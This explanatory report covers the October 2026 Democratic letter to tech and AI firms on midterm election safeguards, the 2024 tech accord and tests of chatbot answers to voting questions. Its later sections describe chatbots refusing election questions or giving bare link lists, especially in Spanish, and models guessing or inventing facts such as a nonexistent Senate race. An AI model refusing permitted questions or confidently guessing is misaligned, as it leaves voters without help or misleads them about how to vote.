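# The October 2026 Democratic letter to technology and AI companies on election safeguards

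## The letter, its authors and its requests

Four senior Democrats in the US Congress sent the October letter to technology companies shortly before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. They were Senators Alex Padilla of California and Mark Warner of Virginia, and Representatives Jim Himes of Connecticut and Joseph Morelle of New York. The four accused social media companies and AI developers of doing less to protect elections than they had done before or had promised to do. They asked for stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content.

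Nextgov, a news site that covers technology in the federal government, reported the letter on October 20 in DiMolfetta's *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (2026), so the letter dates from October 20 at the latest. Targeted News Service, which redistributes official press releases, carried Padilla's announcement with the date October 21. Searches did not find the letter's full text, so its exact date, the names of the companies that received it and the wording of its requests are unconfirmed. Padilla's release describes the recipients only as "Tech CEOs".

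### Four authors, two kinds of committee

Each of the four authors is the most senior Democrat on a congressional committee, a position usually called ranking member when the party is in the minority. Republicans held the majority in both chambers in 2026, so none of the four chaired a committee. A ranking member can write letters and ask questions but cannot issue a subpoena alone. Democrats gain that power when they take over both chambers on January 3, 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

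Padilla is ranking member of the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, and Morelle holds the same post on the Committee on House Administration. Both committees oversee the running of their chambers. They also handle elections, partly because the Constitution makes each chamber the judge of its own members' elections, including disputed seats. Their work extends to federal election law and campaign finance. Padilla oversaw California's elections as its secretary of state before entering the Senate. Talking Points Memo's *Task Force Leader Says* presents Morelle as the leader of a House Democratic task force on the security of the 2026 vote.

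Warner is vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, a title given to its senior minority member, and Himes is ranking member of the House intelligence committee. The committees deal with elections because they oversee the spy agencies, which are among the likeliest to notice if a foreign government runs a covert campaign to sway American voters. The Senate committee spent more than three years investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and devoted one volume of its report to social media.

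In September 2025 Warner and Padilla wrote to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, because they were concerned that she might have told the agencies to stop disclosing attempted foreign interference. They asked for a briefing by October 10 (Warner, 2025). If the government stops disclosing interference, the public depends more on what the companies find and choose to publish, which may help explain why two intelligence overseers signed a letter about social media content.

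Bills that regulate technology companies as businesses mostly go through committees other than the signers', chiefly Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce. Padilla's release describes the signers as "Key Democratic Committee Leaders" and mentions no Republican in its headline, so a company could read the letter as oversight, party politics two weeks before an election, or some of each.

### What they asked for

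Padilla's release puts one line of the letter in its headline, urging companies to "enhance--not reduce" their election security efforts "in the final days before the 2026 midterms". The timing limits what the request could achieve. In two weeks a company can assign more reviewers, answer election officials faster or apply an existing rule, but it can hardly design and test a new detection system. Many Americans have also already voted early or by mail by late October.

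According to DiMolfetta's summary, the requests concern false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. These are aims that leave the choice of measures open. They also apply differently to AI developers and social media companies. An AI developer controls what its chatbot answers and what its image or voice generator produces, while a social media company controls what spreads on its platform, regardless of who made it or how.

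False voting information means untrue statements about when, where, how or whether a person can vote, or about how votes are counted. In a well-known case from January 2024, a robocall impersonating Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote that Tuesday, the day of the state's presidential primary. Senator Mark Warner cited the call in a letter to technology companies in March 2026. Voters were unusually vulnerable to such falsehoods in 2026. *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups published in June by Verified Voting, a nonprofit that works on election technology, argued that changes in election law and widespread redistricting had left voters confused about where and how to vote. Voters who already suspect that the rules have changed have less reason to doubt a post announcing another change.

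A foreign influence campaign is a coordinated effort, directed from another country and usually concealed, to sway opinion or voting. In September 2024 US authorities acted against an alleged Russian operation that had built websites to look like those of real news organisations, including Fox News and the Washington Post. According to ThePrint, Warner asked technology executives at a Senate hearing that month, "How does this get through?" He then asked the companies how many Americans had seen the material and how many advertisements had promoted it. Legislators put such questions to the companies because the platforms hold the records of views and ad purchases. A campaign of this kind need not rely on false statements, since an article on a counterfeit news site could be accurate and still deceive its readers about who wrote it and why.

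Deceptive AI content means images, audio or video made or altered with AI to make people believe something was said or done that was not. In September 2026, AI-generated posts with false news about the health of Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, went viral. In *Warnock Calls Out AI Developers, Social Media Companies, After Bizarre Health Hoax* (2026), the senator asked what would happen if somebody did the same to candidates hours before an election. Something similar happened in Slovakia in 2023, when a fake recording of a party leader talking about rigging the vote spread online shortly before election day. A fake released that late leaves little time to disprove it.

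The definition depends on what people come to believe, so using AI doesn't by itself make a video deceptive. An obvious cartoon of a candidate falls outside the definition even if AI generated every frame. Campaign advertising comes closer to meeting it, and much of the dispute in 2026 was domestic. Senator Mark Warner (2026) complained in March about AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, had released. By October candidates were hiring lawyers over AI-made attack ads, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. These cases are harder for a company than an anonymous fake because they involve political speech by a known political actor.

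The three threats overlap. The New Hampshire robocall was both false voting information and deceptive AI content. Labeling the voice as artificial would not have fixed the false information, because listeners would still have been unsure whether to vote on Tuesday. Anyone can also type the wrong election date into a post without using AI, and a synthetic media detector would not flag it.

### Honest error, and attacks on voting machines

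People often pass on wrong voting information in good faith. A neighbour might share the polling place from the last election, or a chatbot might repeat a registration deadline from an outdated web page. "Misinformation" usually means any false claim, or one that its speaker believes, while "disinformation" means a deliberate lie. A voter who goes to the wrong building is equally badly off in either case, so the definition of false voting information above does not depend on motive.

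The right response depends on the motive. A correction and a link to the local election office will usually be enough for the neighbour, and better source material will usually fix the chatbot. Someone who invents a polling place to keep people from voting will post again from another account, so the company has to look at the account and its connections as well as the claim. Deceptive AI content often has a maker who intends to deceive and thousands of sharers who think it is real. It would be unfair to treat the sharers as liars, but the fake will keep spreading if the company leaves their copies alone.

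The threats in the October letter affect what voters believe, whereas attacks on voting systems change the records of an election by altering a voter registration database or the software that tallies ballots. State and local officials defend these systems with some federal help. Padilla and Morelle raised that issue separately in September 2026, when they wrote to the secretary of homeland security to ask why the administration had not distributed money that Congress had set aside to protect state and local elections, as McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms*.

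The two subjects overlap when someone falsely claims that machines switched votes. This is false voting information because it concerns how votes are counted, and it can do harm even if no machine fails. Such claims can come from people in office. Less than six months before the midterms, Padilla, Warner and Senator Gary Peters of Michigan objected to what *Padilla, Warner, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations* (2026) calls "unsupported public claims about voting system vulnerabilities" by the Trump administration. It is hard for a company to write a simple rule for such claims. Voting equipment can have real flaws, and researchers who report them do a public service, so the rule has to distinguish a claim that a machine has a weakness from a claim that someone used the weakness to change the result. It may also have to apply to statements by federal officials.

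Officials can help by explaining the count before anyone can misdescribe it. Padilla and other Senate Democrats published such a guide on October 23. It encouraged people to vote early and explained what to expect from the count, according to *Padilla, Schumer, and Senate Democrats’ Election Protection Task Force Release Report* (2026).

### Warner's "fairly testy letter" and the companies' response

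On October 21, Warner told Virginia reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 of the largest technology companies. He said they had "hugely failed" to keep their promise to remove AI-generated election fakes or clearly label them as artificial. The Alexandria Brief, a local news site, reported the remarks in Belmore's *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (2026).

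He was very probably talking about the October letter, because the call took place a day after Nextgov's report and the subject fits. But Belmore's article describes a letter that Warner sent, without mentioning the other three authors, and Warner had already written to technology companies on his own that year. The figure of 25 recipients is therefore only a good guess for the October letter. Warner's summary is also narrower than the requests DiMolfetta describes, since it covers AI fakes but not false voting information or foreign campaigns.

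Warner was seeking reelection on November 3 against the Republican Bert Mizusawa, a retired Army general. He had a personal stake in how platforms handled fakes of politicians, and a public quarrel with big technology companies may not hurt a candidate. Every House seat was also on the ballot, while Padilla's term runs until January 2029. Warner's "hugely failed" accusation could still be right, but it came from a candidate and needs supporting evidence, which he did not give in those remarks.

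It is unclear whether any company answered the four authors directly. Some of the leading AI developers set up special teams for the election. Newton (2026) reported this on election day in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* and called the approach "an old playbook". A war room here is a temporary group that watches for trouble and quickly decides how to respond. The timing alone doesn't show that these teams were a response to the letter, since companies commonly plan for an election months ahead.

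## What the companies had promised, and how to check it

The charge of "backsliding" that DiMolfetta reported depends partly on what the companies had promised. Their main promise was the 2024 tech accord, which technology companies announced on February 16 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political leaders and security officials in Germany.

### The 2024 tech accord

Twenty companies joined the accord at its launch, according to their press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). The Munich Security Conference's page on the accord now lists 27. Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn run social networks. Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Inflection AI, LG AI Research, OpenAI and Stability AI develop AI models, as do Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which also have many other businesses. The rest are the chip designer Arm, the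 data storage company NetApp, the security firms Gen, McAfee and Trend Micro, the media verification specialists TrueMedia and Truepic, and GitHub, Intuit, Nota and Zefr.

The signatories' website carries the full text, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). It has eight commitments, which the companies undertook to pursue "through 2024":

1. Develop technology that identifies realistic AI-generated images or certifies where content came from, and work toward attaching machine-readable information to AI-generated audio, video and images.
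2. Assess their AI models to understand how people might use them to make election fakes.
3. Seek to detect such fakes on their platforms.
4. Seek to "appropriately address" the fakes they detect, with respect for free expression.
5. Share good practice with one another and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how they deal with election fakes, for instance by publishing their policies.
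7. Keep consulting civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support public education about the risk.

The accord is narrower than the October letter. It applies to convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake the appearance, speech or actions of candidates, election officials and similar figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It doesn't cover written text, so a chatbot that types out the wrong registration deadline doesn't breach it. It covers foreign influence campaigns only if they use such AI-generated media. The signatories also left out research models and tools meant mainly for other businesses.

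Much of the wording commits a company only to trying. Each company will "seek to" detect fakes and "work toward" marking them, so one that makes a feeble attempt can still say it tried. The fourth commitment gives two examples of addressing a fake: publishing a policy and working to provide context so that people can tell the item is artificial. The text contains no mention of removal, and it includes a request that platforms take care with satire and political expression.

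The accord is also voluntary, with no reporting schedule, auditor or penalty. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called its pledges "entirely unenforceable". The Associated Press report that PBS carried, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, suggested that the vagueness had probably helped to win over such varied companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the latitude, saying that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies". He had a point, since a chip designer and a video app could hardly accept the same detailed duties, but such loose terms also make it hard to hold either company to its pledges.

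Nobody appears to have renewed the accord for 2026. In February 2025 Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, published a call to improve on it at that month's Munich Security Conference. The conference held a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections, with 25 representatives of companies, governments, universities and civil society, but its page on the event mentions no new agreement. Individual companies have continued parts of the work. OpenAI published a midterm plan in May 2026 that built on the 2024 commitments, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*.

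### Warner's letters and the civil society letter

Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, was the first to ask the signatories how they were keeping their commitments. On May 14, 2024, he sent them nine questions and gave them ten days to answer, according to his office's announcement, *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). His questions included whether companies attached provenance data (a signed record of how a file was made and edited) to media made with their products, and whether they required the same of businesses that resold their tools. He also asked how victims of impersonation could report it and whether platforms would join a shared database of content that broke their rules.

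In August Warner's office published the replies with *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), which lists replies from 20 companies: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Arm, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Intuit, LG, McAfee, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, Stability AI, TikTok, Trend Micro, TrueMedia, Truepic and X. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not respond. Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) put the number at 19. Warner thanked the companies for engaging but complained of a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies, and said few offered clear ways to report impersonation.

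He wrote again on March 16, 2026, to 17 companies. Nine had signed the accord: Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap and TikTok (addressed as TikTok US). The other eight never had: Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, Midjourney, Pinterest, Reddit, Synthesia and xAI. The letter, which his office printed in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), was much more detailed than the 2024 text.

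Warner had six requests for companies that make AI models or editing software:

- attach provenance data and prominent visible watermarks to what their products create;
- write the same duty into the licences of companies that resell those products;
- share detection methods with platforms, other vendors and trustworthy news organisations;
- staff a rapid-response channel through which journalists and civil society groups can have suspect media checked;
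- give victims of impersonation a way to report it;
- look for impersonation campaigns themselves and warn the people targeted.

Warner made ten requests of platforms, repeating the last two items above. He also asked them to set and enforce clear terms on manipulated media, check uploads for provenance signals, and build or buy detectors for fakes that lack those signals. He wanted them to work with news and civil society groups and to help candidates and election officials authenticate their own posts. The remaining requests were to share information with one another, consider releasing their detection tools as open source, and keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules.

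Several of these requests would be easier to check than anything in the accord, because a database, for example, either exists or doesn't. But they were a senator's requests, so a company could ignore them without breaking a promise.

Warner invited the companies to commit publicly to his measures. No set of replies like the one from 2024 is publicly known, though some recipients published election plans. Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that by June 10 OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans and Google had apparently updated its elections page. OpenAI's plan came close to Warner's first request, with watermarks and provenance data in generated media and a public tool for checking images. That request hardly applied to Anthropic, whose models don't generate images, video or audio. Meta had a 2026 statement that covered AI in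 advertising but not safeguards for its own AI models. Microsoft appeared to have no updated plan, and xAI had no clear election policies. Bernard noted that in 2024 some companies had published key statements after June, so the companies may have filled these gaps before November.

Other requests followed that spring and summer. Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer asked about political reliability and balance in chatbots in their *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026). The open letter that Verified Voting published followed on June 17. Its 24 signers, among them the NAACP and Common Cause, set out six measures. They asked companies to:

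- attach durable provenance data to AI content and label it;
- restrict election-related uses of their tools, and have chatbots send voting questions to official sources;
- let users report violations, and act on the reports quickly;
- publish transparency reports before and after the November election;
- limit AI-powered cyberattacks and help election offices with security;
- "commit, or re-commit" to the 2024 accord for future elections.

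The groups wanted more than the accord had offered. They asked platforms to bring back professional fact-checking in the United States and to apply stricter procedures from 90 days before the election until officials certified the results. The transparency reports they wanted would contain figures, such as how many election-related problems a company found, how it found them and what it did about them. Outsiders could use such figures to compare one election with another. The groups asked companies for meetings rather than written answers, so any replies may have stayed private.

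### How the Brennan Center scored the accord

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is the fullest attempt to check the 2024 promises. It was published three days before the accord's first anniversary and draws on three sources: the companies' replies to Warner, the *Progress Update* that signatories posted on the accord's website for February to September 2024, and answers to a request the center sent in December 2024. About 85 percent of the companies had replied to Warner, fewer than half contributed to the progress update, and 12 of the 27 answered the center's request.

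The evaluators rated each company on each commitment, separately for each of the three sources. The center explained the ratings in its appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). "Met" required specific actions that covered most of the examples in the accord's text. "Partly met" was for claims that were too general or covered only part of the commitment. A company that submitted nothing, or skipped the commitment, received "not met or no information provided". The evaluators marked a commitment not applicable if it made no sense for the company's business, such as a content policy for a chip designer. They took every claim as true without checking any independently.

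A company's final score on each commitment was its best rating from the three sources. Adding up the final scores on the Brennan Center's company-by-company sheets gives these totals:

| Commitment | Met | Partly met | Not met or no information | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2. Assess models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| 3. Detect fakes | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
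| 4. Address fakes | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 5. Cooperate across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 6. Inform the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 7. Consult outside experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 8. Support public education | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 59 | 62 | 20 |

Excluding scores marked not applicable, companies met 38 percent of their commitments by their own account, partly met 30 percent, and did not meet or did not document 32 percent. Only Google and OpenAI scored "met" on all eight commitments. NetApp and Zefr scored "not met" on all eight.

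X's final scores all rest on its letter to Warner, because it sent nothing for the progress update or to the Brennan Center. The letter did not address the commitments on technology, model assessment and industry cooperation, and X scored "not met" on all three. On detection, X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation and described reporting channels for impersonation and for election officials. The evaluators scored this "partly met" because X named no detection technology. X's only "met" was on addressing fakes, where it cited rules against misleading synthetic media and election interference.

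The other three commitments were rated "partly met". X told Warner that anyone could inspect the ranking algorithm for its community notes (corrections that users write and rate), but it gave no figures on the removal of election fakes. It described work with election officials but none with civil society groups or academics. For public education, it again offered community notes, but no campaign to teach people about fakes.

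### A broken promise or an undocumented one

X received three "not met" scores because its letter left out three subjects. It may have done nothing on them, or it may have done something and not mentioned it. The same uncertainty applies to every company's "not met" ratings. According to the Brennan Center, missing submissions accounted for 65.5 percent of these ratings and skipped commitments for the other 34.5 percent, so none was given because a company was found to have broken a commitment.

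Inflection is the clearest example of how a company's score could improve without any change in its safety work. It ignored Warner and the progress update, and on that record it would have scored "not met" on all eight commitments. After it answered the center's December request, it scored one "met", six "partly met" and one "not met". OpenAI likewise had "not met" for assessing its models until it described its testing in December.

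A company may also fail to reply for mundane reasons. The Brennan Center (2025) published the request to Amazon along with the companies' answers. The request went to a press office address a week before Christmas and began "To Whom It May Concern". Amazon did reply, but if another company missed such an email, its failure to reply would be weak evidence of how it treats election fakes.

The sixth commitment was a promise to inform the public, so a signatory that had something to report but published nothing still broke it, whatever it was doing in private. The "met" scores deserve the same caution as the "not met" scores, since they rest on the companies' own accounts. The center recommended that any future accord specify what companies must report and have them pay into a common fund for independent audits.

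### A test for backsliding

To check a charge of backsliding, a reader first needs to know who made the promise, its exact words and how long it was meant to last. The reader can then compare the protection the company gave before, using its old policies, transparency reports or staffing figures, with what it gives now. If the company has replaced one measure with another, the reader also needs to know whether the new one does the same job.

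Past and current figures are often the hardest part to get. In August 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin of California led 18 lawmakers in asking Meta how its election staffing and budget for 2026 compared with those for 2020 and 2024, as Graham (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards*. Asking about two earlier years was sensible because a company could have cut staff since 2020 but added some since 2024. Even a smaller team wouldn't prove that safeguards had weakened, because better software may now do part of the work.

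Meta has replaced outside fact-checkers in the United States with community notes. Whether the notes are an adequate replacement depends on what the fact-checking was for. If its purpose was to reach people who had seen a false polling date, the two systems can be compared on how many such posts get a correction, how many people see the post without it and how quickly it appears, since a correction made after the November 3 election is too late to help voters.

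Depending on the answers, most complaints will fall into one of three kinds. One is a broken promise, meaning a promise that was still in force when the company failed to keep it. According to Bernard, OpenAI decided to accept no political advertising in the 2026 cycle, so selling a campaign advertisement in October would have broken that promise.

The accord's steps ran only through 2024, so a signatory that stopped sharing technical signals about fakes in 2025 would be doing less than before without breaching it. But a signatory may have made other promises that lasted longer. Amazon and several others, for example, had also joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023, which covered marking AI-generated audio and images and had no fixed end date.

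The last kind is a withdrawn policy that the company never promised to keep. The accord did not require any company to employ fact-checkers. The Brennan Center's sheets record that Meta cited its fact-checking network in its 2024 answer to Warner, but Meta did not promise to keep the network.

All of these can be backsliding, and a voter who loses a protection is no better off because the company's promise had expired. But they call for different criticism. A company that breaks a promise has been unreliable. If it drops a policy it never promised to keep, it may have a defensible reason, and the argument should be about whether the policy worked.

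Warner said in October that companies had "hugely failed" to keep a promise to remove or clearly label AI fakes. That description doesn't fit the accord well. Its signatories promised only to work toward labels, not to remove fakes, and that commitment ended with 2024. To show that a company broke a promise, Warner would need to cite the company's own rules or another pledge still in force, and a fake that the company left up despite that rule or pledge.

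## Getting chatbots to answer voting questions correctly

The 2024 tech accord did not cover the text that chatbots write, a possible source of false voting information. It is hard to say how many voters that text reaches. The newsletter Anchor Change reported a poll in which 9 percent of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a voting decision. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post article, cited a survey in which 2 in 5 Americans had used AI to look up election information. Part of the gap may come from people who read the AI summary above their search results and don't think of that as using AI.

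### How a chatbot gets a voting rule wrong

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to write answers. That text stops at a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. If a voter asks about a 2026 deadline and the model doesn't search the web, it can draw only on older text, much of it about earlier elections. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. DeepSeek's model gave election dates from 2024 15 times and treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers.

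Most voting questions also have no national answer. States write the rules and counties fill in details, so an answer that is true in Colorado may be false in Texas. The ISD researchers repeatedly saw model answers suggesting that anyone may return another voter's ballot. Some states restrict this, and someone who returns a neighbour's ballot there could be committing a crime.

Courts and legislatures change voting rules, but web pages with the old rules stay online. Arizona gives voters some time after the election to fix a mail ballot signature that officials cannot verify. Voters used to have five business days in federal elections, but a temporary law cut this to five calendar days through 2026. The deadline was Sunday, November 8, and a voter who trusted the old rule could have waited until Tuesday, November 10. Of the six models, only Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did not give the outdated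 deadline. For Pennsylvania, each model's answer in at least one language was that a mail ballot could be rejected solely because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong, though a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

Searching the web gets around the cutoff but makes the answer depend on what the search turns up. On October 20, 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey data. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, found 869 AI answers that quoted the firm's numbers, across 15 races. None of the answers it collected cited Wedgewood's own website. The numbers had mostly come through respectable-looking poll aggregators. A false voting rule could reach chatbots the same way and, unlike a fake poll, send someone to the wrong polling place. Schaul and Duncan traced many errors in AI-written voter guides to websites that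 seemed to be partly AI-written.

A model may also answer without good information. Developers often score models on tests that give credit for a right answer but none for "I don't know", so guessing raises their scores. When the Post's reporters asked ChatGPT for a voter guide to an address in Missouri, the guide included a US Senate race that did not exist. More commonly, according to the ISD researchers, models stated a conditional or recently changed rule as if it were certain.

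Even a model that has the right rule may not mention it. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identifier, but in 2026 a ballot without one still counted if the signature matched. When the researchers asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the digits and only 4 explained the fallback.

### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

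Several organisations measured how often such errors occur. The nonprofit States United ran two rounds of tests, described in its *AI and Elections* (2026). Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbot answers, included elections in a wider study of news topics, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). IFPG hired the consulting firm Dewey Square Group to question seven AI products about 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) published interim results a week before the election in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

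| Test | Products and size | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google AI; 497 answers, six states | Factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's |
| States United, January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI; 402 answers, three states | No factual errors, but many incomplete answers |
| Forum AI, reported by The Star, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok; over 3,100 questions on many news topics | Factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers; nearly 52% for Grok |
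| ISD (de la Fuente and colleagues), June 2026 | Six models; 2,400 answers, ten states, English and Spanish | Outdated or inaccurate: 12% of ordinary answers in English, 18% in Spanish |
| IFPG (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner), October 2026 | Seven products; a sample from a project with 151,872 answers | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics outdated or inaccurate; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
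| Washington Post (Schaul and Duncan), October 2026 | Six chatbots; over 3,000 voter guides, every US county | Chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time |

The rates range from zero to more than a third mostly because the testers asked different questions and counted different failures. States United asked basic questions, such as when the general election was, and counted an answer as inaccurate only if official websites contradicted a claim in it. Its second round covered more kinds of question than its first and still found no false claims, so the improvement looks real. But ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about governors' races.

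The ISD researchers were stricter. They first wrote full answers from official sources, including exceptions and pending changes. An AI model flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts then graded each ordinary answer by hand as accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated or wrong. "Incomplete" meant that the core of the answer was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or lose a ballot. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of the ordinary English questions, and Gemini to 84 percent. Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61 and 66 percent.

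All six models did worse in Spanish. Overall, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 to 55 percent, mainly because the Spanish answers left out steps and exceptions. Muse Spark's share was only 38 percent.

Chatbots probably serve the average American voter better than these figures suggest. The researchers chose the ten states partly because of their recent rule changes and disputes, and they reached five of the models through a software connection that may lack safeguards found in the consumer apps. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models mean little.

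IFPG's researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings when NPR reported them, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Still, two groups using different methods found ChatGPT much more accurate than Claude, so that gap is harder to dismiss than either group's exact error rate.

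Chatbots did better against well-known falsehoods. The ISD team also asked leading questions, such as whether a voting machine could flip a vote, and the models refuted the false or misleading claim 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish. They affirmed it in 1 or 2 percent of answers. The Brennan Center's tests between February and August 2026 also found that chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracies, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Fact-checkers have written a great deal about rigged machines but very little about Arizona's signature deadline, and the ISD researchers suspected that this coverage explains the good results. They warned that models might do worse on a new or very local rumour.

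### From an error rate to a lost vote

Suppose, for illustration, that Americans put 10 million voting questions to chatbots before an election. An error rate of 2 percent would produce 200,000 wrong answers. At the rates IFPG measured, 1.39 million answers (13.9 percent) would be outdated or inaccurate, including 590,000 (5.9 percent of all answers) that could mislead a voter. IFPG's rates are only a rough guide to the country, because it studied close races and people use ChatGPT far more than Claude or Copilot.

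The number of lost votes would be much smaller. If half of the people who got a misleading answer checked it with an election office, 295,000 would still believe it. If one in ten of those people then lost their vote because of the error, 29,500 votes would be lost. If nine in ten people checked instead of half, the loss would be 5,900. That increase in checking would prevent as many lost votes as cutting the rate of misleading answers from 5.9 to about 1.2 percent. The shares of people who check and who lose their vote are invented, but the example shows why a company that can't yet remove every error should make checking easy.

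Some errors matter far more than others. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late, and a voter who relied on that date would have arrived too late to vote. Models' answers often limited witnesses for a Minnesota absentee ballot to registered Minnesota voters and notaries, although any adult US citizen can serve. That error creates unnecessary work for voters, and some may give up. Claude gave registration deadlines that were too late for a Michigan district, but Michigan residents can also register in person on Election Day. Texas closes registration about a month before the election, so the same mistake there would prevent the voter from voting.

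How people check a chatbot's answer also matters. Asking a second chatbot would have been little help with the Arizona deadline, since five of the six models gave the same outdated rule.

### The safeguards and their costs

Live search is the usual remedy for old training data. In ISD's test, some ordinary answers cited no source, probably because the model had not searched, and only a third of those were complete. But the models could search throughout the test and still gave some wrong answers. Citing more pages did not help either. Gemini and GPT-5.5 were the two most accurate models, though Gemini cited about three times as many sources. Among the five models with cost data, the average answer cost from 1.7 cents with DeepSeek to 17.5 cents with GPT-5.5. Completeness rose with the price, which gives companies that offer free answers a financial reason to provide less complete ones.

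A link to the election office lets voters check the answer at the source. Such a link is easy for a company to add, yet States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in only 39.4 percent of its answers. The figure was 88.2 percent for questions about the nearest polling place, presumably because the model could not provide the address and had to refer the voter elsewhere. A link helps only if people click on it and the official page is current. The ISD researchers urged election officials to remove old pages and PDFs, which takes staff time. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reported after the midterms that officials needed more resources and better coordination with AI companies.

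A company can also show a fixed answer from a database that people maintain, instead of letting the model write one. Democracy Works, a nonprofit, compiles such data with state and local officials. This protects against made-up answers, but someone has to keep the entries current for thousands of jurisdictions, and the software has to find the right entry even when a voter's question doesn't closely match it. In one ISD question, an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline for changing an address asked whether they could still vote. The answer depends on where the person moved and where they cast the ballot, and 7 of the 12 replies were wrong or outdated.

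Refusing to answer prevents errors but leaves voters without help, and they may turn to a worse source. Around February 2, 2026, while States United was testing Google's AI search feature, it began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. The average answer had been 224.5 words long, and the new ones had nine. They contained more links than before, including some to government sites, but did not indicate which was the official one. Refusals can also affect some voters more than others. In IFPG's test, 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

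Testing chatbots before the election could catch many of these errors while there is time to fix them. Companies would need an answer key for every state, updated whenever a rule changes, and graders who know election law.

### What the developers did for the midterms

Anthropic published the most test results. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In another test, with more than 600 variations of questions about the midterms, Opus searched the web 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 95 percent.

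Neither test measured whether the answers about voting rules were right. ISD's researchers graded the same model, Sonnet 4.6, two months later and found 64 percent of its ordinary English answers accurate and complete. The results don't conflict, since a model can follow its policy, search the web and still give an outdated deadline. ISD's test also left out one of Anthropic's main safeguards, a banner on Claude's website that sends people who ask about voting to TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works. The banner stays correct even when the answer below it is wrong, but it only helps voters who trust it.

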